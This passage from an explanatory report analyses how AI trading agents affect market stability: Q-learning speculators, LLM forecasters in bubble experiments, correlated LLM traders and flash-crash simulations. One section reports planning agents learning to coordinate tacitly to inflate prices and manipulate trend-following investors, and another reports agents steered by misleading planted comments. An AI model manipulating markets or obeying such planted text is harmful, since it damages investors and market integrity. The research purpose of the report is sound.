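In the simplified example, best responses work as they do in the Cournot market, so four speculators who all used them would overshoot by more each time. The Q-learning programs, by contrast, eventually settled in every session. They build their estimates from many past results and explore less and less, which probably keeps them from reacting too strongly to each other's latest move.

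The programs took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle, in a market whose rules never changed. At one period a second, day and night, that is between about eight months and nearly 1,600 years. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, argues that experiments on programs carry over to real markets better than experiments on people, because programs have no awareness of being in a laboratory. That removes one difficulty, but a real market would change long before most of these programs had finished learning.

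Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" when there is no agreement or intent. The distinction matters legally but does not affect whether the market is stable.

Q-learning investors can do more harm where everyone may rush to withdraw. In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) studied investors deciding whether to withdraw money from a mutual fund. When there was a risk of default, the Q-learning investors withdrew too much, which made the fund more fragile. The same caution that kept trades small in the speculators' market increased withdrawals from the fund.

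### Speculators who plan ahead

The programs discussed so far mostly react to past results. A later paper by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (2026), describes speculators with an added planning module that anticipates how a trade now will change the market later. They trade alongside positive-feedback investors, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and arbitrageurs, who trade against mispricing but have limited means to do so. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026), the research shows how AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors.

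Suppose trend followers respond to each price rise by buying enough to push the price up by a further half of that amount. If an asset's value rises by 10 and the price follows, their buying adds 5, then 2.5, and so on, until the price is nearly 20 above where it started. Speculators who bought early can sell to the trend followers near the top.

It is difficult for speculators to inflate a price and then sell together. Once the price is far too high, each speculator wants to sell before the others. If no large bubble forms, the others can do little to punish a speculator who abandoned the plan. In the simulations, the programs still learned to coordinate without communicating, through rules triggered by price. When trend-following was strong, they bought together, inflated the price and then sold together. Goldstein describes the fall as a "crash-like reversal". The simpler Q-learning programs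 didn't produce this pattern.

Foresight reduces price swings in a cobweb market. But a speculator who foresees that others will chase a trend earns more by buying first, which makes the trend larger. Bradford De Long and colleagues made this argument about rational human speculators in 1990. The simulations also show that programs can find the strategy by trial and error.

But the price path that Goldstein presents starts with a real increase in the asset's value, and the speculators amplify the resulting price rise before reversing it. Dou says that the speculators create bubbles as well as exploit them, but those bubbles could also start from a real increase in value. A test that held the asset's value constant would show whether the speculators can create a bubble without an external shock.

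The speed of the fall depends on how many speculators sell at once, and the programs learn when to sell from prices they all see. Neither α nor any other setting directly determines this speed, and a designer could not measure it by testing one program alone.

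## Language models as price forecasters in laboratory markets

The Q-learning speculators needed millions of periods to learn one market. A language model can forecast a price from the first period, so economists can give it an experiment designed for people and compare its results directly with theirs.

In the simplest of these experiments, the agents forecast prices but don't trade, and a formula turns their forecasts into a price. The researchers therefore know exactly how forecasts affect the price, and differences between groups in the same market come from how the groups forecast.

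### Six forecasters and one formula

Six people sit at separate computers and forecast the price of a good for 50 periods. Each person sees past prices and their own forecasts, but not the others'. They earn money only for accuracy, and they earn nothing for a forecast that is off by 7 or more.

Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2009), in *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback*, used this design to compare a negative-feedback market, like the cobweb, with a positive-feedback one. If F is the average of the six forecasts, the two formulas are:

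negative feedback: price = 60 − (20/21)(F − 60) + a small random shock

positive feedback: price = 60 + (20/21)(F − 60) + a small random shock

In both markets the equilibrium price, or fundamental value, is 60. The formulas differ only in one sign, but this changes how much people earn when they all make the same error. Suppose all six people forecast 70. Under negative feedback the price is about 50.5, so they are wrong by 19.5 and earn nothing. Under positive feedback the price is about 69.5, so they are wrong by only 0.5 and earn almost the maximum.

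The 78 participants formed six groups with negative feedback and seven with positive feedback. Under negative feedback, prices swung widely for about five periods and then settled close to 60. Anufriev, Hommes and Philipse (2011), in *Evolutionary selection of expectations in positive and negative feedback markets*, report that prices in four of the seven positive-feedback groups were still oscillating after period 20. Prices in the other three had stabilized, but not at 60.

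People also made similar errors without seeing each other's forecasts. An earlier working paper on the experiment, *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems* (Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues, 2004), split the squared forecast errors into a part common to the group and a part that differed between its members. The common part averaged more than 60% of the total under both kinds of feedback.

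A slightly different market produced much larger swings. Cars Hommes and colleagues describe it in *Expectations and bubbles in asset pricing experiments* (2008). The good is now a share that pays an average dividend of 3 per period, while money in the bank earns 5%. Today's price depends on the average forecast of tomorrow's price:

price = (F + 3)/1.05

The fundamental value is again 60, which is the dividend of 3 divided by the 5% interest rate. Participants knew both numbers, so they could have calculated it. But five of the six groups produced bubbles. The price peaked at an average of about 790 and then crashed. The paper attributes the bubbles to trend-chasing.

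### How much extrapolation a market can take

Suppose all six people forecast the last price plus g times the last price change. With g = 0 this is the cobweb farmers' naive forecast. Let x be the price's distance from 60, and leave out the random shocks. Under negative feedback,

x(t) = −(20/21)[x(t−1) + g(x(t−1) − x(t−2))].

This is the equation for the simplest mode of the firm network, with k = 20/21 and γ = 1. With naive forecasts, each deviation is 95% as large as the last and has the opposite sign. The market therefore converges, although a deviation takes about 14 periods to halve.

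Solving for the stability threshold as in the firm network gives 1 = (20/21)(1 + 2g), so g = 1/40, or 2.5%. Forecasters who expect even 3% of the last price change to continue will destabilise this market.

Under positive feedback the minus sign in front of the equation disappears, and the price overshoots in slow swings instead of jumping from side to side. The size of these swings is multiplied by the square root of (20/21)g each period, so they grow once g exceeds 21/20, or 1.05. Anufriev and colleagues give the same two thresholds. Anufriev and Hommes show in *Evolutionary Selection of Individual Expectations and Aggregate Outcomes in Asset Pricing Experiments* that, in the share market, g must stay below 1 plus the interest rate, again 1.05, for the price to be stable.

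The stability threshold for g is the same in the share market, but forecasters exceed it more easily by extending a trend. When people forecast today's price from yesterday's, extending the trend in a straight line means g = 1, which is just stable. In the share market, they forecast tomorrow's price before they know today's, so extending the trend means adding the last price change twice. This makes g = 2, almost twice the threshold.

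The table applies the share market's formula to six identical forecasters who start with a forecast of 50. As in the experiment, forecasts must lie between 0 and 1,000.

| Period | Price with g = 1 | Price with g = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| 3 | 51.8 | 52.2 |
| 5 | 54.5 | 60.7 |
| 7 | 58.0 | 91.3 |
| 9 | 61.5 | 193.6 |
| 11 | 64.4 | 528.2 |
| 13 | 66.2 | 955.2 |
| 15 | 66.8 | 912.6 |
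| 17 | 66.0 | 524.0 |
| 18 | 65.2 | 2.9 |

In both columns, the price starts too low and rises towards 60, which creates a trend. With g = 1, this trend makes the price slightly overshoot 60 before it turns. With g = 2, it produces a complete bubble and crash without any external shock. The crash starts only because forecasts can't exceed 1,000. Once they reach this limit, the price stops rising, so the forecasters no longer see a trend and the price slips. They then extrapolate the fall.

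People's forecasts fit these thresholds well. Heemeijer and colleagues estimated simple forecasting rules for 40 participants. Under negative feedback, 16 of 19 rules showed no significant extrapolation. Under positive feedback, 15 of 21 rules extrapolated significantly, with g between 0.28 and 0.97. Prices are stable at all these values in the positive-feedback market, but would explode in the negative-feedback market. Anufriev and Hommes took a g of 0.4 as typical of weak trend-followers and 1.3 as typical of strong ones in an earlier version of the share market. When they fitted these rules to the 2008 experiment, the strong trend-followers, whose g is above the threshold, dominated while the bubbles grew.

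Anufriev and colleagues explain why people extrapolate in one market and not in the other with a model in which forecasters switch to whichever rule has recently been more accurate. Under negative feedback, extrapolation causes swings that it then forecasts badly, so people drop it. Under positive feedback, it creates the trend it forecasts, so more people adopt it. Even under negative feedback, extrapolation never quite disappears in the model. When the price is steady, all the rules give the same forecast, so trend-following is as accurate as the others and some forecasters return to it. The price ends up alternating between 59.74 and 60.26 without any shock, a cycle small enough for ordinary noise to hide.

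### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 take the test

In March and April 2024, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues ran Heemeijer and colleagues' experiment with groups of six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The instructions were close to those given to the human participants. Each agent had to explain its reasoning before giving a price forecast.

Under negative feedback, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both oscillated before reaching equilibrium. People usually reached it within ten periods, while GPT-4 took 10 to 15 and GPT-3.5 about 25. GPT-3.5's swings sometimes grew before they shrank. Under positive feedback, GPT-3.5 produced large, slow swings and hadn't reached equilibrium by the end. GPT-4 settled quickly, but slightly above 60, much like one of the human groups.

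To compare strategies, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues fitted this rule to each forecaster:

forecast = u × last price + v × own last forecast + (1 − u − v) × 60 + g × last price change

When u and v add up to 1 and g is zero, u is the adjustment fraction and the latest price is the target. The regression then estimates u from the agent's behavior. Under negative feedback, the language models' forecasts looked naive, with u close to 1. The paper's discussion is inconsistent with this result, because it says the models were less naive than people and stayed closer to their old forecasts.

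The table compares the estimates of g with the thresholds.

| Market | Threshold for g | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative feedback | 0.025 | Average of 0 | Close to 0 |
| Positive feedback | 1.05 | Average of 0.67 | GPT-4 close to people, GPT-3.5 higher |

Like people, the models extrapolated where the market rewarded it. But under negative feedback, naive forecasters are only just inside the stability threshold, so a little extrapolation by some agents could explain why GPT-3.5's swings grew for a while.

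The stability also depended on how many of its own earlier answers an agent could reread. Even though the agents always saw the full price history, GPT-4 didn't converge in either market when it could reread only its last answer, but it did when it could reread three or more.

The agents' explanations did not reliably match their forecasts. Near the top of one GPT-3.5 bubble, an agent wrote that it expected the price to rise further, then cut its forecast by 2.5, which was enough to stop the rise. The researchers attributed the cut to noise, as they had set the model's temperature, which controls how much chance enters its answers, to a high value.

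### Fifteen models in the share market

In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) tested 15 language models in the more bubble-prone share market, with six copies of the same model in each run. They defined a bubble as a price above 300, five times the fundamental value, for at least three consecutive periods. Other reasonable definitions gave nearly the same classification of the 188 runs.

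The table converts their results into prices. A bubble's rise starts when the price passes 60 for the last time before the peak.

| Forecasters | Runs | Runs with a bubble | Average peak price | Periods from 60 to peak | Periods to lose half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMO-Think | 17 | 100% | 954 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 | 100% | 919 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| o3-mini | 6 | 100% | 913 | 7.5 | 13.7 |
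| o3 | 6 | 100% | 810 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 15 | 40% | 428 | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| People (2008) | 6 | 83% | 790 | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6 | 0% | 61 | – | – |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 6 | 0% | 60 | – | – |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 6 | 0% | 60 | – | – |

The seven models not in the table, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o Mini, never produced a bubble but didn't forecast well. Prices in their markets wandered, with average peaks between 61 and 95, and at least 79% of the agents made systematically biased forecasts.

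With the four models that always formed bubbles, the price took 6.6 to 8.2 periods to rise from 60 to its peak. Straight-line extrapolation (g = 2) takes eight periods in the calculation above, so these models probably extrapolated at least that strongly. Saxena and colleagues didn't estimate g, but they found that bubbles were most common where agents used curved extrapolation, such as assuming that a percentage increase would repeat.

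These bubbles are endogenous because the price formula has no random term, so the only noise comes from the models' own answers. Reducing that noise made little difference. Across nine combinations of temperature and memory, 56 of 58 runs with Qwen3-14B produced a bubble.

Saxena and colleagues scored the models on tests of mathematics, science and coding, and found bubbles mainly among those in the middle of the range. These models could extrapolate a price curve and based their forecasts on it. Weaker models didn't extrapolate well enough to drive the price up, while the strongest calculated that the share was worth 60 and kept forecasting that price.

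An experiment on a single model supports this explanation. Qwen3-14B can run with or without a reasoning stage, in which it works through a problem before answering. Bubbles formed in all 20 runs with reasoning on and in none of the 40 runs with it off. When the researchers left reasoning off but changed the prompt to encourage curved extrapolation, bubbles formed in 52% of 40 runs. A designer could therefore move this market across its stability threshold by rewording a prompt, without changing any setting that appears to control speed.

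The strongest models may have been steady partly because they were familiar with the experiment. When the researchers showed them the instructions, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash could name the original 2008 paper. Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because o3 also recognised the paper and still formed a bubble every time. A more serious limitation is that the fundamental value takes one line of arithmetic, 3 divided by 0.05. The value of a real share is never that simple or certain, so a model that is steady here might still chase trends in a real market.

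### Mixed markets

Saxena and colleagues then put six different models into one market. Two of them, Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think, always formed bubbles in markets made up only of their own copies. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash stayed at or near 60, and the other two, R1-Llama and Gemma, forecast imperfectly but did not form bubbles.

A simple calculation suggests that this market should be stable. If m of the six forecasters always forecast 60 and the rest extrapolate, the threshold for g rises from 1.05 to 1.05 × 6/(6 − m), which is 1.26 with one steady forecaster, about 1.58 with two and 2.1 with three. Three steady forecasters would therefore be just enough to keep the market stable when the other three extrapolate in a straight line, and only two of the six models in this market were prone to bubbles.

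Yet about half of the 50 runs produced a bubble. The steady models had changed their forecasts. If both GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash had kept forecasting 60, the price could not have risen much above 650, but it went well beyond that.

The same six models could produce a calm market in one run and repeated bubbles in the next. In 12% of runs, the first 25 periods were fairly calm and the bubble came in the second half, so a long test in which the market stayed calm wouldn't have revealed the danger. These late bubbles may depend on noise in the models' answers. None appeared in 37 runs at lower temperatures, and if they were equally common there, the chance of seeing none would be only about 1%. The other kinds of bubble did appear at lower temperatures, so noise alone doesn't explain those.

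To see how the steady models changed, the researchers placed one of them among five copies of Qwen3-14B. Both GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash began by forecasting 60, earned little as the price moved away, and switched to following the trend. Anufriev and colleagues had modeled the same switching in people. Switching makes sense for each agent, because a forecast of 60 is worthless when the price is 500, but it removes a forecast that was holding the price down.

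GPT-5 Mini switched gradually, blending the fundamental value with the trend before dropping the fundamental value. Gemini-3-Flash soon began to predict the other agents' forecasts and base its own on those predictions.

| Sixth agent | Its average earnings | Average earnings of each Qwen3-14B | Periods from 60 to peak | Periods to lose half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 536 | 388 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
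| GPT-5 Mini | 320 | 406 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Another Qwen3-14B | – | – | 6.6 | 8.6 |

Bubbles burst faster with Gemini-3-Flash in the market than with six copies of Qwen3-14B, and they built up more slowly with GPT-5 Mini. Gemini-3-Flash earned more than GPT-5 Mini, so a user choosing between them on earnings would pick the model that made the market more volatile.

Gemini-3-Flash had an unfair advantage, however, because it sometimes referred to the price formula, which the researchers hadn't given it. The agents earned points for accurate forecasts rather than trading profits. A real investor who kept valuing the shares at 60 could sell them at 900 and keep the money. The experiment therefore leaves out a reward that real markets offer for resisting a bubble, although an investor who bets against a bubble too early can lose a great deal before it bursts.

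### Why other researchers found calmer markets

Several earlier experiments suggested that language models would calm markets. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) ran markets in which agents also placed orders to buy and sell. Each market had 20 copies of one model and lasted 30 rounds. The share had a constant fundamental value of 14.

Calculated from the reported squared errors, the typical gap between the price and 14 was about 0.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.9 for GPT-4o, 1.8 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2.4 for Mistral Large, 4.2 for Grok-2 and 5.1 for GPT-3.5. It was about 21 for the average price in 19 human markets under nearly identical conditions. Some models showed traces of a bubble. Grok-2's price rose and crashed, and GPT-3.5's climbed without crashing, but both prices stayed far below those in the human markets.

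Saxena and colleagues cite two more papers from 2025 with similar findings. Matteo Muntoni found that older models formed fewer bubbles than people, and Ji Wang and colleagues found that recent reasoning models stuck to the fundamental value.

Much of the disagreement disappears when the models are compared by type. Henning and colleagues tested older models without a separate reasoning stage, and Qwen3-14B formed no bubbles either when its reasoning was off. Wang and colleagues' result matches what Saxena and colleagues found for GPT-5 Mini and the two Gemini models. The bubbles came mostly from models between these two groups, which the earlier experiments may have missed.

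The mix of agents matters too. Henning and colleagues ran three markets with four copies of each of their six models. Prices stayed near 14 in two of them, and the third formed a noticeable bubble, though smaller than people usually produce. Three runs are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the result resembles what Saxena and colleagues found in their mixed markets, where the same line-up could produce a bubble or not.

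Market design probably explains some of the rest. Henning and colleagues told their agents that every share would pay exactly 14 at the end, so anything paid above that would be lost at a known time. Orders also had to be within 20% of the last price, which limited how far the price could move in a round. The share market of 2008 has no final payment, and one period's forecasts can double the price. But design can't be the main reason the models in *LLM Trading* produced calmer markets than people did, since the people had the same final payment and 20% limit.

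These results don't establish how the OpenAI and Anthropic models now trading for Robinhood's customers would behave. Saxena and colleagues tested no Anthropic model, and Henning and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is long out of date.

### What slower adjustment would do

None of these experiments set the agents' adjustment speed. Each agent chose a forecast, and the formula used it in full immediately. All six agents updated together, once every period.

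The equations do show what a lower speed should do. Suppose that the forecast entering the price formula closes only a fraction γ of the gap between the old forecast and the one that extrapolation suggests. In the share market, the stability threshold is then

γ = 1.05/g,

provided g is above 1.05. For strong human trend-followers, with g = 1.3, the threshold is about 0.81. For straight-line extrapolators, with g = 2, it is about 0.53. With γ = 0.5 and a starting forecast of 50, straight-line extrapolators would push the price to a peak of about 66 instead of 955.

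This differs from the simplest positive-feedback market, where the gain is above 1 and slower adjustment can only delay a bubble. In this market the gain is only 20/21, so the price would return to 60 if nobody extrapolated, and slower adjustment gives that weak pull time to bring the price back. In the negative-feedback market, agents with the average human trend coefficient of 0.67 would destabilise the price at full speed but not with γ below about 0.62.

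The calculation assumes that agents keep the same g when the market slows down, but language models may not. Gemini-3-Flash changed its strategy within a single run in response to what the other agents were doing. Trends also last longer in a slower market, which could lead a model to extrapolate them further. If g doubled, the highest safe γ would halve. Researchers could test whether g changes by adding the fraction γ to the price formula and leaving the agents and their instructions unchanged.

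## Language models as traders in simulated markets

In the forecasting experiments, a formula turned the agents' opinions into a price, so no agent could give its opinion more weight by betting more money on it. A trading agent also decides how many shares to buy or sell. The size of its orders and how far they move the price determine how quickly the market corrects a wrong price and whether it overshoots.

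### What the agents' orders have in common

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, split each order from a language model into two parts:

order = λ × (fair value − price) + residual

Here λ measures how aggressively an agent trades against a wrong price. An agent with λ = 1.25 buys 25 shares when a share worth $120 trades at $100. The residual is the rest of the order. It can include mistakes, but also reactions to a recent trend, a news story or a shortage of cash.

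Residuals move the market only to the extent that they agree. If each agent's residual has variance σ², and ρ is the average correlation between them, the average residual of N agents has variance

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/N.

This is the same calculation as for the synchronised firms in the 2014 model. The second term vanishes as the number of agents grows, leaving the first, which Ross and colleagues call the risk floor.

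To measure the floor, which is the variance that remains in the average residual however many agents there are, the researchers gave seven language models 64 market scenarios with different mispricings, trends, volatility and analyst opinions. The variance of a single model's residual was 0.021 and the floor was 0.010, which implies a correlation (ρ) of about 0.48 between the models' residuals. At that correlation, the standard deviation of a very large group's average residual is about 70% of a single agent's.

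The correlation was higher between models that scored better on general capability tests unrelated to finance. Whether two models came from the same company made no clear difference. A broker that buys its models from several companies may therefore get less variety than it expects.

Three things weaken this result. The seven models form 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so one unusual model could shift much of the evidence. The residuals also come from a straight-line fit, so if every model stops increasing its orders once the mispricing is large, all the residuals will show the same pattern, and a sensible limit will look like a shared error. Finally, a higher correlation raises the floor only if the residual variance doesn't fall enough to offset it. If ρ doubles and σ² halves, the floor doesn't change. Ross and colleagues acknowledge this, but they report one floor for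 the whole panel and don't compare the floors of weaker and stronger models.

Other evidence on herding is mixed. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, cites Federal Reserve experiments in which language models followed the crowd less than people did. It also cites a study in which models copied the analyst ratings in their prompts. The two findings are compatible, because agents that never copy one another will still trade in the same direction if they read the same material and reason about it the same way.

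Agents may keep moving together even when this worsens their results. In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) ran a small trial in which 11 agents repeatedly chose one of two sides, and those on the less crowded side won. A single copy of Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better than ten copies of a weaker model. When six of the 11 agents were Gemini 3.1 Pro, those six did worse than the others. Giving each agent a private random number to base its choice on didn't restore the advantage, because the agents rarely followed it. A designer who wants agents to act differently from one another probably has to build the variation into the code rather than suggest it in a prompt.

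### A speed threshold in the price rule

Ross and colleagues then put language models into a market with one share. Its fair value starts at $100, jumps to $120 a third of the way through the 100 rounds, and drops to $90 after another third. Some traders are copies of one language model, which see a noisy estimate of the fair value. The rest are noise traders, who buy and sell at random. After each round, the price changes as follows:

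new price = old price + δ × (net purchases ÷ number of traders)

The price impact, δ, is how many dollars the price rises when the traders buy an average of one share each. It is smaller in deeper markets.

As language models replaced noise traders, the average distance between price and fair value (the tracking error) fell steadily for all three models tested. In markets without noise traders, the most aggressive model had the smallest tracking error.

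Ross and colleagues don't calculate a stability threshold, but their price rule implies one. Let s be the share of traders that are language models, and suppose that the noise traders' orders and the residuals cancel out. If the price is G dollars below fair value, the average order is sλG shares, so the price rises by δsλG. The remaining gap is

(1 − δsλ) × G.

This has the same form as the cobweb multiplier, with δsλ in place of γ(1 + k). The price approaches fair value from one side when δsλ is below 1, overshoots but settles when δsλ is between 1 and 2, and overshoots by more each time when δsλ is above 2. The table shows the price impact at which δsλ would reach 1 and 2 for each model in a market without noise traders.

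| Model | λ | Tracking error | Overshoots above δ = | Diverges above δ = |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1.51 | $1.33 | 0.66 | 1.32 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | $1.69 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | $2.10 | 0.87 | 1.74 |

If half the traders were noise traders, both limits would double. If the agents acted on the previous round's price instead of the current one, the price would diverge when δsλ exceeded 1 rather than 2.

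Ross and colleagues don't state the δ they used or report any runs in thinner markets. Their results suggest that δ was well below these limits. More aggressive trading reduces the tracking error only while the market corrects too slowly, and it worsens the overshooting once δsλ is above 1. If the two jumps in fair value caused nearly all the tracking error, the errors in the table correspond to a δ of roughly 0.2. In that case, each round closes 20% to 40% of the gap, and the market would have to be five to ten times thinner to diverge.

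A market can also reach the threshold without becoming thinner, because λ counts shares and so grows with the size of an agent's account. If every customer deposited ten times as much money and the agents scaled up their orders to match, λ would be ten times as large, and a market with a δ of 0.2 would be past the threshold even though nobody had changed the agents' code.

Near the threshold, the agents' residuals also push the price further from fair value, as random shocks did in the cobweb market. Suppose λ is 1.25 and all agents have the same random residual, typically one share in size and redrawn every round. The price is then typically $0.30 away from fair value when δ = 0.2, and $3.10 away when δ = 1.5, which is still just stable.

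Past the threshold, limits on cash and shares would keep the price swings within a fixed range. Under this price rule, the price differs from its starting level by δ times the average number of shares that traders have added to their holdings. If all traders are agents that start with 20 shares and can't sell borrowed ones, then with δ = 1.5 the price can't fall more than $30 below its starting level. Their cash similarly limits how far the price can rise.

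The cash limit might loosen over time as the agents take money from the market maker, a dealer that always offers to buy and sell. They trade with it at quotes within 0.25% of the old price, so in an overshooting market they would buy near the bottom of each swing and sell near the top, gaining cash at its expense each time. A real market maker would widen its quotes or stop trading, which would make the market even thinner.

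In a deep market, the same limits can stop a correction. With δ = 0.2, the price can rise from $100 to $120 only if each agent adds 100 shares, and an agent that runs out of cash stops buying even if the share is still cheap. Ross and colleagues identify these limits as the main source of shared residuals in their simulation. The agents started with the same portfolio, so they hit their limits at about the same time.

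These runs can't establish whether language models cause crises without an outside shock, because every reported run includes the two jumps in fair value. Volatility rose with the share of language models, but that doesn't show instability, since a price that quickly follows a $20 jump changes more per round than one that doesn't respond.

Aldridge (2026), in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, proves that volatility alone can't identify the kind of feedback in a market. In the paper's model, a market of trend-followers and a market of traders who bet against the last price move have identical volatility. But price moves tend to continue in the first market and reverse in the second, so when news and feedback are equally strong, a run of falling prices lasts an average of 6.3 periods in the first and 1.2 in the second. In the market of Ross and colleagues,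 overshooting would show up as repeated reversals after each jump. The zero-shock test, which holds fair value constant while gradually raising δ, would be a more direct check.

### When the agents read the same misleading commentary

A further experiment introduced a shared error by showing each agent eight comments in every round asserting that its estimate of fair value was 25% to 30% too high. The tracking error now rose with the share of language models. With no noise traders left, it was five to seven times as large as in a market with only noise traders.

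Every order moved the price towards fair value when the comments were neutral, but with misleading comments the share fell to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Slower trading would not have corrected this error, because the agents shared it. If every agent believes the share is worth $80 when it is worth $100, the price settles at $80 for any δsλ below 2.

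The most capable of the three models placed the most orders in the wrong direction, which fits the argument that better models can make a market worse. But the comments also included instructions for the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the result may partly reflect how well each model follows instructions. Each condition had only three runs, and real news is rarely as unanimous as these comments were.

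### Whole positions within four minutes

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, studied agents that sell much more abruptly. They first asked three language models what to do with 300 shares in 108 situations. The situations differed in the recent price change, whether the position was losing money, and whether there was a bad headline about the company. When there was a bad headline, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash always sold, and GPT-5.6 Luna sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they sold all or nearly all the shares.

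The models differed more when only the price had moved. Luna never traded without a headline. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price fell 6% and its position was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall, but sometimes sold if its position was losing money.

Wang and Saxena then simulated an hour of trading with up to 800 agents that made decisions the way these models had. The share is always worth $100, and value traders buy when the price is below that. Each agent decides once every 240 seconds, the time one published design took to reason through a decision. The agents' decisions are spread evenly over each 240-second interval.

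The simulation starts with one of three triggers. The first is a false headline, which lowers the price by only 0.1% if no agents are present. The second is a sale of 120,000 shares by an outside investor over ten minutes, and the third is a larger, faster sale that causes a fall about as deep as the Flash Crash of 2010. The table shows how far the price fell below $100 on average.

| Traders present | False headline | Moderate outside sale | Sale as large as in 2010 |
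|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 Luna agents | 9.6% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 DeepSeek agents | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| 400 Gemini agents | 9.5% | 4.6% | 10.8% |

A model that doesn't react to price changes, like Luna, can start a crash after a headline but can't deepen one that is under way. DeepSeek can do both. The figures for Gemini are the least certain, because it seldom sold on price alone and the simulation relies on nine answers per situation. When Wang and Saxena resampled those answers, the share of runs with 800 Gemini agents in which the moderate sale led to a crash ranged from 0% to 100%.

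The 400 agents together own 120,000 shares, the same number the outside investor sells in the moderate case. The market falls 2.6% when that sale takes ten minutes, but more than 9% when the agents react to the headline within four minutes.

Most of the difference follows from the value traders' behavior. They buy 80 shares a second for each dollar the price is below $100, so steady selling of 80 shares a second keeps the price $1 below that level. The outside investor sells 200 shares a second, which lowers the price by $2.50. If all 400 agents sell within four minutes, they sell 500 shares a second, which lowers it by $6.25. The rest of the fall probably comes from bunching. Each agent sells its 300 shares in a single order, and an order's price impact rises as much as fivefold when the market becomes volatile, so a few orders close together can push the price far below its average path.

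### From rare to certain

Wang and Saxena define a flash crash as a fall of at least 5%. After the false headline, 100 DeepSeek agents caused a flash crash in 2% of runs, 150 agents in 30%, and 200 agents in 92%. With 300 or more agents, every run had a flash crash, whichever model the agents used.

In this transition, the size of the fall increases with the number of sellers, and most runs pass the 5% mark at about the same number. This differs from the stability thresholds in the cobweb market and in the price rule above, where small deviations begin to grow by themselves. With perfectly smooth selling, it would take about 320 sellers to hold the price $5 too low, but bunched orders lower that number to fewer than 200. When Wang and Saxena kept the price impact of an order constant, 200 agents no longer crashed the market in any run.

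DeepSeek's reaction to falling prices is closer to a true instability. After a 6% fall, 89% of its agents that are losing money choose to sell. If 400 agents do so over four minutes, they sell about 445 shares a second, enough to keep the price a further $5.60 lower. Each dollar of the first fall therefore causes a further fall of about 93 cents, a gain just below 1. With more agents or faster decisions, the gain exceeds 1, and each fall causes a larger one until the agents have nothing left to sell.

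A market can withstand small disturbances and still collapse after a large one. DeepSeek sells readily only after a large price fall, so a test that uses only a small disturbance could miss this danger.

The simulated share is so thinly traded that an outside sale of $12 million moves its price by 2.6%. In a market five times as deep, it took 1,500 agents to cause a crash in every run. Wang and Saxena point out that this is about 1% of the accounts that Robinhood's customers had opened for agents by September 2026, but all 1,500 agents would have to hold the same share and use the same model. The experiment also assumes that each agent puts its whole position into that share.

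With 200 agents, the market crashed in nine of ten runs when Luna made live decisions separately for each agent during the ten minutes after the headline. It crashed equally often when the decisions came from the table of measured answers.

### Order size, timing and staggering

Wang and Saxena also varied the agents' speed in several ways, which few studies of language-model traders have done. The table gives their results for DeepSeek agents, with a mixed population in the last row. The last column shows the average fall after the outside sale that causes a 9.2% fall without agents.

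| Change | 200 agents: headline runs with a crash | 400 agents: headline runs with a crash | 400 agents: fall after the 2010-sized sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: whole position, every 240 seconds | 93% | 100% | 17.3% |
| Decisions every 120 seconds | 100% | 100% | 24.6% |
| Decisions every 60 seconds | 100% | 100% | 35.9% |
| Each agent has its own interval, 60 to 600 seconds | 0% | 13% | 13.3% |
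| Sale split into two orders | 13–17% | 100% | 13.2% |
| Sale split into four orders | 0% | 100% | 11.2% |
| Equal mix of the three models | 92% | 100% | 12.8% |

The price fell much further when the agents made decisions more often. In the cobweb market, frequent updates did no harm as long as each one was small and used a fresh price. These agents also use fresh prices, but each sells everything in one update, so a shorter interval only makes the same sales happen in less time. If 400 agents all sell within a minute, they sell 2,000 shares a second, enough to keep the price $25 too low.

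Splitting each sale into several smaller orders helps because the orders bunch less and value traders have time to buy between them. But with 400 agents, the headline still crashed the market in every run, because even smooth selling by that many agents lowers the price by more than 5%.

With 400 agents, giving each agent its own decision interval was the only change in the table that prevented most headline crashes. With 600 agents, 97% of runs crashed despite this change. The row with varied intervals is probably the most realistic, since real customers choose different schedules for their agents, but it would be less realistic if a news alert triggered all the agents at once.

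Mixing the three models hardly changed the response to the headline, since all three sell on bad news. It did reduce the fall after the outside sale, because a third of the agents used Luna, which does not react to price changes. Variety therefore helps only if the models respond differently to the particular trigger.

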